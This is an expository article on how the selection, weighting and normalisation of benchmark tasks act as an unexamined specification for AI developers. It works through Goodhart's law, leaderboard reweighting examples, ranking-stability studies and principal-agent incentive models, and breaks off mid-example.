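# Task-suite Goodhart: how the choice of tasks becomes an unexamined specification

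## Why is choosing the tasks the same as stating a goal?

Task-suite Goodhart is a problem in evaluating artificial intelligence. Developers and buyers want to know broad things about a system, such as whether it is capable, useful or safe, but no test measures these directly. So they score the system on many narrow tests and combine the results into one number. Someone has to choose the tests, decide how much each one counts and decide when to drop it. Once people compete on the combined number, those choices act as a goal for everyone involved, even if nobody examined them as one, and none of the scores measures whether the choices were good. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its link with what it measures once people optimise for it.

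A task, or game, is a narrow, well-defined problem with a rule that turns performance into a score. A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks whose scores people report together as evidence about something broader. The aggregate score is a single number that combines the scores on all the tasks in the suite. A specification is a statement of what a system should achieve. Sometimes people write it down, but often they only imply it through what they reward.

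### Why split the aim at all

The main argument for narrow tasks is that people who disagree about what makes an assistant useful can still agree on who won a game of chess, or on how many of a hundred programs ran correctly. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces this argument to the Common Task Framework, which Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US military's research agency, promoted from the 1980s. The framework required public training data, enrolled competitors and a referee to score their entries. Researchers who used to get results about twice a year could now run an evaluation every hour.

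The early common tasks, mainly speech recognition and machine translation, were jobs people wanted done, so researchers mainly had to check whether the test resembled the job. Raji and colleagues object to the later practice of treating certain suites as measures of "general" vision or language understanding. They compare these suites to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world but has rooms such as the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall. If a suite really measured a general ability, they argue, its makers would choose the tasks systematically, from a theory of that ability. The existing suites look to them more like "samples of convenience", built from whatever data a team has to hand. One of their examples is the UCI repository, an early public collection of datasets, where researchers competed for years to classify irises and mushrooms. The machine-learning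 researcher Kiri Wagstaff complained that this work seemed to have had no impact on botany or mycology.

A list of tasks chosen for convenience functions as a specification even if nobody intended it to. Presumably nobody who uploaded the iris data meant to declare that classifying irises mattered, but researchers could show a higher score by building a better iris classifier, and not by solving a problem that botanists actually had.

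A universal score would replace a hand-picked list of tasks with a single formula that covers all tasks. The best-known proposal, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, counts every computable task and weights each by its complexity. No computer can calculate this score exactly, and *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that it may lean too heavily on the simplest tasks.

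### The decisions inside the number

Without such a formula, most suites use some kind of average. The general form is a weighted sum:

A(x) = w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … + wₙzₙ(x)

Here x is a system, zᵢ(x) is its normalised score on task i, and wᵢ is the weight of that task, meaning how much it counts in the combined score. The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, so in a plain average of n tasks each weight is 1/n. Normalisation puts scores with different units on a common scale, usually like this:

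zᵢ(x) = (sᵢ(x) − floorᵢ) / (ceilingᵢ − floorᵢ)

The raw score is sᵢ(x). The floor is the raw score that earns no credit, and the ceiling is the raw score that earns full credit.

To fill in these formulas, a designer has to decide which tasks to include, how much weight to give each, and where to set the floors and ceilings. Later, the designer also has to decide whether to retire a task, either by removing it from the suite or by no longer reporting it. The usual reason is saturation, which occurs when leading systems score so near the ceiling that the task no longer separates them.

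Take two imaginary systems, X and Y, with scores from 0 to 100.

| Task | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 90 | 60 |
| Translation | 40 | 70 |
| Coding | 60 | 55 |
| Summarising | 50 | 65 |
| Second board game | 88 | 58 |

If the suite contains only chess, translation and coding, with equal weights, X leads Y by an average of 63.3 to 61.7. X's 30-point advantage at chess cancels Y's 30-point advantage at translation, so X leads only because it scores five points higher at coding. Without any change to either system, adding summarising as a fourth task puts Y ahead by 62.5 to 60, while adding the second board game instead keeps X ahead by 69.5 to 60.75.

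The three-task suite gives the same result as a five-task suite in which summarising and the second board game have weight zero. So a designer who leaves summarising out has still given it a weight. The designer may think summarising is worthless, may have lacked the money for good test data, or may not have thought of it. The ranking is the same in each case, and a developer who improves summarising gains nothing on the score. The specification that the suite implies therefore contains a value judgement about summarising, even if the designer doesn't share it.

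A designer who records what users ask for and weights the tasks by frequency is still making a judgement, which is that common requests matter most. That judgement is defensible, but someone who needs to rescue a corrupted database once in ten years may care more about that request than about a thousand routine ones. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) sets out a frequency-based procedure for coding assistants, but warns that any selection which follows observed frequencies "pushes rare intents toward zero". It therefore recommends separate stress tests.

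### Weights that nobody chose

Tasks can also gain weight by accident. If the second board game requires much the same skill as chess, the designer who added it gave half of the total weight to board games, probably without meaning to. Treating the two games as one category with a third of the weight returns the scores to 63 and 61.3. A plain average lacks clone invariance, the property that adding a copy of a task or system leaves the ratings unchanged.

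*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes a suite of 19 vision tasks in which two tasks, one on counting objects and one on their distance, use the same images, so that kind of image counts twice. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) rated 12 benchmarks by how sharply they separate models and how much they add to the benchmarks already chosen. Four of the 12 accounted for 78.5% of the total rating, but an equal average would give the other eight two-thirds of the weight.

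Normalisation also shifts weight. Suppose the designers decide that a translation score of 30 is worthless and 80 is as good as anyone needs, so they rescale 30 to 0 and 80 to 100. X's 40 becomes 20 and Y's 70 becomes 80. Y now leads the original three-task suite by 65 to 56.7, although each weight is still one-third. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, the reward for a page-layout task is the average page saving on the worst family of cases, divided by 0.40 and capped at 1. Someone had to choose that 40% ceiling, above which a larger saving earns no extra reward. Balduzzi and colleagues, working with Atari video games, instead set each game's scale by the lowest and highest scores among the agents they compared. That avoids an arbitrary ceiling, but a new record on one game would lower the other agents' normalised scores on it.

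Under some aggregation rules, a task's effective weight can vary with how the system performs. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found this in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark in which agents try to make software run faster. Under the benchmark's leaderboard rule, a few tasks with little speed-up can account for most of the score weight.

Each task also involves choices that the formula doesn't show, such as the metric. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) notes that scoring a benchmark on running time implies a search for the fastest hardware or implementation, while scoring it on accuracy implies that the aim is good predictions. The task's name can also mislead. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compared coding benchmarks on three properties of the code changes they call for, and every pair differed on at least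 two. SWE-bench and SWE-Gym Lite differed on all three, even though both consist mostly of fixing reported issues. Giving "coding" one-third of the weight therefore specifies the goal much less precisely than it seems to.

How much the choice of tasks affects a ranking depends on the systems being ranked. If X beat Y on every task, X would lead under every possible set of weights, and the choice of tasks would affect only the margin. Image recognition in the 2010s came close to this. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt points out that models which ranked higher on ImageNet, the field's main image-classification benchmark, also tended to rank higher on many other datasets. He adds that this stability does not extend to the multi-task suites now standard for language models. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang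 and Hardt, 2024) treats the tasks in such a suite as voters and the models as candidates. In this analogy, choosing the tasks means choosing the voters, which matters most when the voters disagree.

### Goodhart's law

So far X and Y have been held fixed. In practice, developers see the score and work to raise it, so Goodhart's law applies.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, first published in 1975, Goodhart (1984) examined Britain's troubled experience with the approach to monetary control it adopted in 1971. Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the audit of British universities in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997): "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases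 to be a good measure".

Neither wording explains why the link breaks. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. It calls what people want the "goal" and what they measure the "proxy".

- Regressional: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for its error, as a basketball team would if, in an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), it drafted players on height alone.
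- Extremal: strong selection pushes the system into a region where the proxy and the goal no longer go together as they did in the ordinary range.
- Causal: an intervention breaks the causal connection between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises the grades and teaches nothing.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, act on the proxy because they know that somebody will use it.

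For a suite, one can write down where the error lies. Suppose, as a simplification, that the true goal G is also a weighted sum, taken over every task that people care about, with vᵢ as the real value of task i. Then the gap between score and goal is

A(x) − G(x) = Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ) zᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over all tasks, inside the suite and outside it. For a task outside the suite wᵢ is zero, so the whole of its value is missing from the score. Measuring the included tasks more carefully does nothing to close this gap.

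How much harm the gap does depends on its distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law is weak. But if extreme errors are common enough, meaning that they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the very highest scores, and raising the score further tends to make things worse.

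### Three levels of the problem

People often use "overfitting to the benchmark" for three different things, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

Item overfitting means doing well on the test questions but not on fresh questions of the same task. Suppose X's developers accidentally include the chess test positions in its training data. X now scores 96 on those positions and still 90 on new ones. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes how this can happen when samples from one source land in both the training and the test data, when test items have near-duplicates in the training data, or when developers query the same test set repeatedly until their choices fit it.

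Task specialisation is real improvement on the tasks in the suite, accompanied by worse performance on valued tasks outside it. Suppose Y's developers move effort from summarising to coding. Coding rises from 55 to 65 and summarising falls from 65 to 50. On the original three-task suite, Y now averages 65 and overtakes X. The coding gain involved no cheating and would hold on fresh coding questions, but with summarising included, Y's average falls from 62.5 to 61.25.

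Suite selection is influence over which tasks evaluators include, weight, report or retire, not performance on those tasks. If X's developers persuade the organisers to add the second board game, X's lead grows from 1.7 points to 8.75 without any change to either system.

In terms of the weighted sum, item overfitting makes the measured score on a task differ from the system's true zᵢ. Task specialisation changes the true zᵢ, raising those that carry weight and letting others fall. Suite selection changes the wᵢ. Removing leaked questions can only help bring the measured score back to the true zᵢ, and the example of Y had no leaked questions.

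A careful check for leaked test items also can't show whether a model has specialised in a type of task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and similarities of meaning. This is a sensible way to find copied or paraphrased problems. But the training tasks are meant to teach agents to work in a computer terminal, and one of the benchmark groups, Terminal-Bench, tests that kind of work. A model can practise it at length without seeing a single test item. The practice may be just what users want. Whether it amounts to task specialisation depends on what got worse elsewhere, which the search doesn't measure. The search also can't rule out all item overfitting, since repeated queries to a test set can cause it without a leak.

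Hardt compares models to students and warns that a worse model "may have simply crammed better for the test". He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task-specific data before the evaluation, so that all of them are equally prepared. That makes comparisons on the chosen tasks fairer, but it gives no information about summarising if summarising isn't one of them. To catch Y's decline, an evaluator needs to hold out a whole task, not just a set of questions, so that developers don't see it before the evaluation. Somebody still has to choose that task and its weight, so suite selection remains possible.

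## How much does the choice of tasks change who wins?

Adding one task put Y ahead of X, but X and Y are imaginary, and it is easy to invent scores that make a point. A leaderboard that people use gives a better idea of how much the choice of tasks matters.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. The index is a weighted average of scores on nine tasks, and nearly all of it is English text. According to its methodology, the company scores speech and multilingual performance separately, so neither counts towards the index.

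| Task | Category | Weight | Change from v4.3 | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 15% | Kept | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 5% | Kept | Gemini 4 Argon |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 5% | Kept | Muse Wonder Full |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 15% | New | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 10% | Kept | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
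| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 15% | New | GPT-6 Astra |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Science | 10% | Revised | GPT-6 Astra |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | General | 15% | Revised | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| HLE-Diamond | General | 10% | Revised | Claude Opus 5.5 |

FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 coding tasks in real software projects and tests whether a maintainer would accept the result. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The revised version of CritPt, a physics test, omits 30 questions that leading models always got right. The index no longer includes GDPval-AA, SciCode or AA-LCR.

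Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. But six models lead at least one of the nine tasks. Gemini 4 Argon leads AutomationBench-AA even though it trails Opus by 8 points overall, so a buyer who only wanted office automation could reasonably ignore the overall ranking.

### Why the open-weight gap is hard to read

The most striking change in v5 is that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are much further behind the leader. The best of them was 3 points behind in v4.3 and 12 points behind in v5. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models with released weights scored 32, 26 points behind Opus.

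We can't tell how much of the fourfold increase in the gap came from the new choice of tasks, because several things changed at once. The share of the index that uses private questions or answers rose from 45% to 60%. Artificial Analysis also removed easy questions and changed the category weights, which it says were 30% each for agents and general ability and 20% each for coding and science in v4.3. Any of these changes could widen the gap. Private questions would widen it if open-weight developers had tuned their models to public ones, and harder questions would if the old ones were close to saturation.

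There is some evidence that difficulty played a part. Users can choose how much effort a model puts into an answer, and the score difference between the lowest and highest settings also grew in v5, from 10 points to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 20 to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. So v5 seems to widen differences in general. If the open-weight gap had widened by the same proportions, it would have grown to between 4 and 6 points, which leaves much of the actual increase unexplained. Separating the remaining causes would require scores for the same models with one thing changed at a time.

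### Moving 15% of the weight

Reweighting does change one thing at a time. On FrontierCode 2.0, Opus beats Astra by 46 to 42. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Astra beats Opus by 63 to 59. Suppose Artificial Analysis took the 15% weight from FrontierCode and gave it to Terminal-Bench-Science, leaving everything else alone:

Opus: 58 + 0.15 × (59 − 46) = 59.95

Astra: 57 + 0.15 × (63 − 42) = 60.15

Opus loses 1.2 points relative to Astra, which is roughly its whole lead. It is unclear whether Astra would overtake it, because the published totals are rounded and the true lead could be anything from almost nothing to almost 2 points. AA-Briefcase also produces an Elo rating, a score based on comparisons with other models. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka notes that Artificial Analysis freezes this rating for its official total while the published rating can change, so totals that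 outsiders recompute may be slightly off.

The new weights would put 10% on coding and 40% on science. That would be odd for a software company but sensible for a research institute, and the two could choose different weights without either being wrong about the models.

The same arithmetic shows that reweighting can't easily move Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Opus. Kimi scores 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, so moving the science task's 15% weight to Terminal-Bench 4.0 would add about 5 points to its total. Opus would gain at most 1.2 points, since Kimi has the top score on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Even with this change, chosen to favor Kimi, it would still be up to 8 points behind.

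Changing the task weights is even less likely to overturn a large lead. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 topped the index with 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is 7 points above Opus's score at launch. Moving 15% of the weight from one task to another could cancel a 7-point lead only if the leader's advantage were about 47 points larger on the first task than on the second.

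### The Benchmark Lottery

In the best-known experiments on this question, from 2021, Dehghani and colleagues took the scores of more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language-understanding tasks. For each of the 70 ways to pick four of the eight tasks, they ranked the models again by their average score on those four.

Across the 70 choices of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings. About fifty models never came first, so the choice of tasks only decided which of a few strong models won. Many of the models were variations on a single design, with a different activation function or a different way of setting the initial parameters. With models that similar, some of the differences in ranking were probably noise, and rerunning the same tasks might have changed the rankings too.

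The Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB) is the suite of 19 vision tasks in which one kind of image counts twice. Its tasks fall into three categories, which are ordinary photographs, specialist images such as medical scans, and tasks about the layout of a scene. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 models and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. The ranking from the layout tasks alone had a tau of about 0.7 with the ranking from the full suite. Rankings from single tasks averaged about 0.6, meaning that they agreed with the full ranking on around 80% of pairs, and some had negative values. The best model also differed between categories.

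Long Range Arena tests models built to handle long inputs efficiently. The overall winner among eleven models doesn't come first on any of the five tasks that Dehghani and colleagues list separately. It wins because it does well on most of them. Small changes in the suite can therefore displace it, and another model takes first place in two of the four cases where they leave out one task.

The last case, RL Unplugged, tests agents that learn only from recorded behaviour. The suite includes 46 Atari video games, and the ranking on a single game had an average tau of about 0.49 with the ranking by the median across games. The comparison included only seven agents, so each pair ranked differently changes tau substantially. Researchers had often used the mean instead of the median, but a few games can dominate the mean, such as Atlantis, where agents can score orders of magnitude higher than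 humans.

### The same test on newer leaderboards

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) later studied a much larger collection of models, the 4,576 scored on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmarks. Two of the six, a set of reasoning puzzles called BBH and a knowledge test called MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. As expected, dropping MMLU-Pro changed the overall ranking little (tau with the original was 0.946), but the leader fell to fourth place.

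Sha and Zhao then kept all six benchmarks and drew 10,000 sets of random weights. A different model came first in 38% of the draws, and 23 models came first at least once. How worrying this is depends on which weights one considers reasonable. The leader changed in only 12% of draws when the weights were kept close to equal, but in 63% when they could be very lopsided. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in mathematics.

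Sha and Zhao conclude that the choice of benchmarks matters more than the choice of weights. The ranking from the best set of four benchmarks had a tau of 0.943 with the full ranking, and the ranking from the worst set had 0.764. It isn't clear that the two choices can be compared this way, since dropping a benchmark is the same as giving it zero weight. Which choice matters more depends on how far the weights are allowed to vary.

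The disagreements can be larger with fewer models and broader differences between topics. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorted questions from 54 datasets by subject and tested 15 open-weight models on a selection of them. In 31 of the 105 possible pairs of models (29.5%), the one that did better on science did worse on art and sports. English and Korean versions of the same kind of knowledge test also differ greatly in content. The English one leans towards the humanities and social sciences, while 76% of the Korean one is science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Comparing a model's two scores to see how well it handles Korean would partly measure how well it handles science.

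The pattern also appears outside language models. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) ranks models that classify recordings of brain activity, using 22 tasks. When five of those tasks were picked at random, the median rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.92, but the middle 95% of draws ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Someone who runs only one suite of five tasks can't tell how closely its ranking matches the full one.

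### What if one ability explains most of the scores?

In several of these experiments, the winner changed but most of the ranking stayed the same. That suggests a serious objection to worrying about the choice of tasks. If good models tend to be good at everything, almost any sensible list of tasks could be used to identify them, and arguing over the list is a waste of time.

In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) looked for a small set of Atari games that could spare researchers the computation needed to run all 57 in the standard suite. They collected published results for 62 algorithms, put the scores on a logarithmic scale, and searched the possible sets of five games for the one that best predicted an algorithm's median score on all 57. That set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. It accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the median and typically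 predicted it to within about 10%, using less than a tenth of the computation. Ten games were enough to account for 80% of the variation in scores across all the individual games.

Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists have known since 1904 that people's scores on mental tests follow the same pattern, and they call the common element a general factor. To find one, researchers give each test-taker a single number and calculate how much of the variation in all the test scores it can reproduce. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, did this for 156 language models on ten common benchmarks, using data from Artificial Analysis. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and all ten benchmarks were strongly related to it. The usual figure for human tests is 40% to 60%, according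 to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

Not every analysis finds such a dominant factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews earlier work, including one analysis in which a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance and another, of only 29 language models, that separated comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. But those three abilities were correlated, so even the second result is compatible with a good deal of overlap.

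Some of the overlap comes from comparing old models with new ones. The research organisation Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, but warns that models released years apart, such as GPT-2 and a 2025 model, will come out in the same order on almost any test. Krakauer corrected for this by removing the trend over time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The share explained by the general factor fell from 90% to 77%, so release dates can account for only a modest part of the overlap.

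This is strong evidence against the idea that benchmark rankings are arbitrary. The choice of tasks probably doesn't matter much for telling a good model from a mediocre one, provided that someone chooses them carefully. Careful selection matters even for Atari, though. An influential early paper used seven games chosen without any such search, and they predicted the overall median less well than Name This Game did by itself. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) also found that careful selection beat random selection for time-series datasets, though it made little difference for recommender systems.

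### Close contests depend on what is left over

A general factor does much less to settle a contest between models of similar ability. Suppose that system x's score on task i has a part that depends on its general ability g(x) and a part specific to that task:

zᵢ(x) = aᵢg(x) + eᵢ(x)

Here aᵢ is positive and measures how strongly the task depends on general ability, and eᵢ(x) is whatever is left over. The difference between the aggregate scores of two systems is then

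A(x) − A(y) = (Σ wᵢaᵢ)(g(x) − g(y)) + Σ wᵢ(eᵢ(x) − eᵢ(y))

The part with g favours the system with more general ability whatever the weights, so only the part with the leftovers can switch which system it favours when the weights change. The leftovers rarely matter when g(x) and g(y) are far apart, but they decide the winner when the two values are nearly equal, as they presumably are for Opus and Astra. In that case, a factor that explains 75% of the variance across 156 models is of little help in predicting which system wins.

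Even Atari-5 can misrank algorithms with close scores. Two well-known algorithms, IQN and Rainbow, have true medians of 237 and 227, but the medians predicted from the five games are 215 and 225. Both predictions are within 10% of the true values, yet they put Rainbow ahead. When Aitchison and colleagues applied the five games to results from a paper they hadn't used in fitting the model, another close pair swapped places, although the paper's main conclusion still held.

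Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, measured how model rankings change when the questions within a benchmark change. The same logic applies to changing the list of tasks. For each of five benchmarks, they looked for questions that some families of models, such as Llama or Qwen, found unusually easy or hard given their general performance. They kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences between families, and adjusted the weights to preserve the mix of subjects and difficulty. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs of models from different families changed order. Among pairs initially within one percentage point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order on four of the benchmarks.

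Shortening a test makes it noisier, so some of those reversals would have happened anyway. Zheng and Yang checked this with random halves of the same length and mix, which typically reversed 11% to 25% of the close pairs on those four benchmarks. On the fifth, WinoGrande, about a third of close pairs changed order whichever way they chose the half. So it seems that a lead of less than a point often depends partly on luck and partly on which questions are on the test.

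Correlations also depend on which models are compared. Across the whole Open LLM Leaderboard, models that were better at mathematics tended to be better at MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, with a correlation of about 0.5. In a set of 188 better-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao prove that when two tests have a correlation of ρ, no average with positive weights can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both of them. For the 188 models, that limit is 0.42. Any average of the two tests would therefore be a poor guide for a buyer choosing among those models, although the same average would work well enough for ranking the whole leaderboard.

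### Correlations can change once people optimise

Another problem with the objection is that all these correlations come from existing systems. Nobody had designed the 62 algorithms behind Atari-5 to do well on those five games, because nobody had yet singled the games out. That is partly why their scores were a good sign of general ability. We can't tell from the original regression whether scores on Battle Zone and Q\*bert would still rise with scores on the rest of the suite if researchers spent years tuning algorithms to those two games.

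Scores on the five games poorly predict scores on the "hard exploration" games, in which an agent must do a great deal before it earns any points. Scores on Skiing, which awards all of its points at the end, are negatively correlated with scores on several other games. An algorithm could therefore improve on the five while getting worse at Skiing. Aitchison and colleagues recommend separate tests for anyone who cares about exploration. They also provide a different set of games for researchers to use during development, a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law.

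For language models, how much the choice of tasks matters depends largely on why scores on different tasks move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, there is one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The difference would show up only if developers stopped working on some of the abilities. A model optimised for half the tasks would also get better at the other half in a deep world, but not in a contingent one.

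Epoch AI found one hint in favour of the contingent world. A general factor explained about half the variance in its data, and a second, smaller factor combined strength at agentic tasks with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that best fitted this second pattern were all versions of Claude. That matches Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on agentic coding, and suggests that gains there didn't fully carry over to mathematics. But the pattern was only borderline significant, and Epoch AI treats it as weak evidence.

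Krakauer reports a similar hint. On four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to build models that reason at length before answering. We would expect such a drop if developers had started to specialise. But the later group contains just four models, so the drop could easily be an accident of which models had complete scores.

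How much the choice of tasks affects the top of a leaderboard depends on how far training on one task helps with others. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) assumes it doesn't help at all and calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on, using the actual test data, to put a given model in first place. For a suite of 57 subject tests and 22 models, the median was 16 subjects if the leaderboard used a plain average. It rose to about 45 if the leaderboard ranked models by how often they beat other models, because a large win on one subject then counts no more than a narrow one.

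These figures assume that training on some subjects doesn't change the scores on any of the others. This is the extreme case of the contingent world, and it makes the total a poor guide to the 41 subjects the developer ignored. If a strong general factor survived training, those subjects would improve too, and the developer could win by targeting fewer subjects. The leaderboard would be easier to climb, but a buyer could learn more from a high position on it.

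## What does a suite reward that its designers never wrote down?

Even without leaked test data, a developer can respond to a suite by moving researchers, computing time and training data towards the tasks that count. Economists have studied this kind of response for decades, mostly in workplaces.

The classic treatment is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants several things from an employee but can't observe effort directly, so it can only reward measured results. A bigger bonus mostly increases effort when there is one task, but when there are several it also changes how the employee divides their time. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing. Holmström and Milgrom showed that if the neglected work matters enough and nobody can measure it, the employer may do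 best to pay a flat salary, even though a bonus would improve the measurable part of the job.

George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) adds a way to say how bad a measure is. Let f list how much a unit of effort on each task adds to real value, and let g list how much it adds to the score. Baker treats f and g as arrows and looks at the angle θ between them:

cos θ = f·g / (|f| |g|)

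In the simplest case, with no noise and with costs that rise with the square of effort, rewarding the score achieves at most cos²θ of the value that rewarding a perfect measure would. Here θ is the angle between f, which lists how much effort on each task adds to true value, and g, which lists how much it adds to the score. Suppose four tasks are equally valuable and equally easy to improve, and a suite contains two of them. Then f = (1, 1, 1, 1), g = (1, 1, 0, 0), and the share is 50%. If the suite accidentally counts one of its two tasks double, the share falls to 45%, because developers put too much effort into that task.

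Baker judges a score by whether effort that raises it also raises real value. A score and real value can be strongly correlated for other reasons, so correlations between benchmarks across existing models aren't enough to tell whether a suite is a good thing to reward.

### A developer's best response

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to AI benchmarks. In its model, a designer publishes the weights and one developer responds to them. The paper uses v for the suite's weights and w for the real values, the reverse of the notation in the formula for A(x) − G(x).

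The developer chooses a, a list of how much effort it puts into each activity, such as pretraining (the initial training on huge amounts of text) or fine-tuning. The resulting scores are

y = Aa + ε

The matrix A describes how much each activity improves each task, and ε is random noise with covariance Σ. Effort costs ½aᵀCa, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The aggregate score is the weighted sum vᵀy. The developer likes a high score but dislikes cost and risk, so it maximises

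vᵀAa − ½aᵀCa − (r/2)vᵀΣv

where r measures how much it dislikes risk. The solution is a = C⁻¹Aᵀv. Substituting this into the equation for the scores gives an expected performance of Mv, where M = AC⁻¹Aᵀ. The numbers on the diagonal of M show how easily each task improves, and the others show whether work on one task helps or harms another.

The designer wants the most valuable improvement after subtracting the costs of effort and risk:

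W(v) = wᵀMv − ½vᵀMv − (r/2)vᵀΣv

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw

These weights don't have to add up to 1, because their overall size determines how strongly the suite rewards the developer.

Suppose a suite has two equally important tasks, writing code that passes its tests and writing code that other people can read, so w = (1, 1). Passing tests is four times as easy to improve, and the readability score has four times the variance. With r = 1, M = diag(4, 1) and Σ = diag(1, 4), the best weights are 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 for passing tests and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 for readability.

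| Weights (tests, readability) | Expected improvement | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 3.2 and 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.40 | 1.70 |
| 0.8, 0 | 3.2 and 0 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 |
| 1, 0 | 4 and 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 2 and 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 1, 1 | 4 and 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |

Readability gets a fifth of the weight even though it matters just as much. Leaving it out loses only 0.1 and works better than giving the two tasks equal weight.

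Readability has such a low weight because it is both noisy and hard to improve. If it had only one of these problems, its weight would be 0.5. In this model, difficulty is a reason to reduce a task's weight only when there is noise and the developer minds risk. Otherwise, the best weights would equal the real values, since the developer already considers how much effort each task requires.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the score to rank systems. Suppose one system has improved by 3 on tests and 0 on readability, and another by 2 on each. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 put the first system ahead by 2.4 to 2, although the second is worth more, by 4 to 3. Weights that steer developers well can therefore mislead buyers. The designer could publish a second score for buyers, but developers would then compete on whichever score brought in customers.

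### Racing for first place

The case for a low weight on noisy tasks also depends on having a single, risk-averse developer. In an appendix, Haupt and colleagues consider two identical developers competing for a prize. That is closer to a real leaderboard, where the top model gets most of the attention and business.

The formula is the same except that r̃ replaces r. r̃ depends on the gap between the prizes for winning and losing, and it is negative when the gap is large enough. For the two coding tasks, that means a gap of more than about 4, in the same units as the value of the improvements. Developers then spend more on the race than society would want, and noise becomes useful because it makes the outcome partly random, which weakens the incentive to overspend.

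With a gap of 6.2, the formula gives readability about 62% of the weight. So a designer who lowers a task's weight because it is hard to measure is also assuming something about how developers compete. If the top place is valuable enough, the designer should raise the weight instead.

### When the omitted task gets worse

With M = diag(4, 1), a task that has no weight simply stays as it was. But work on one task can also damage another. Engineers who spend the month on passing tests can't spend it on readability, and training on terse solutions might make the code harder to follow. To represent this, put −1 in the two empty places of M:

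M = [[4, −1], [−1, 1]]

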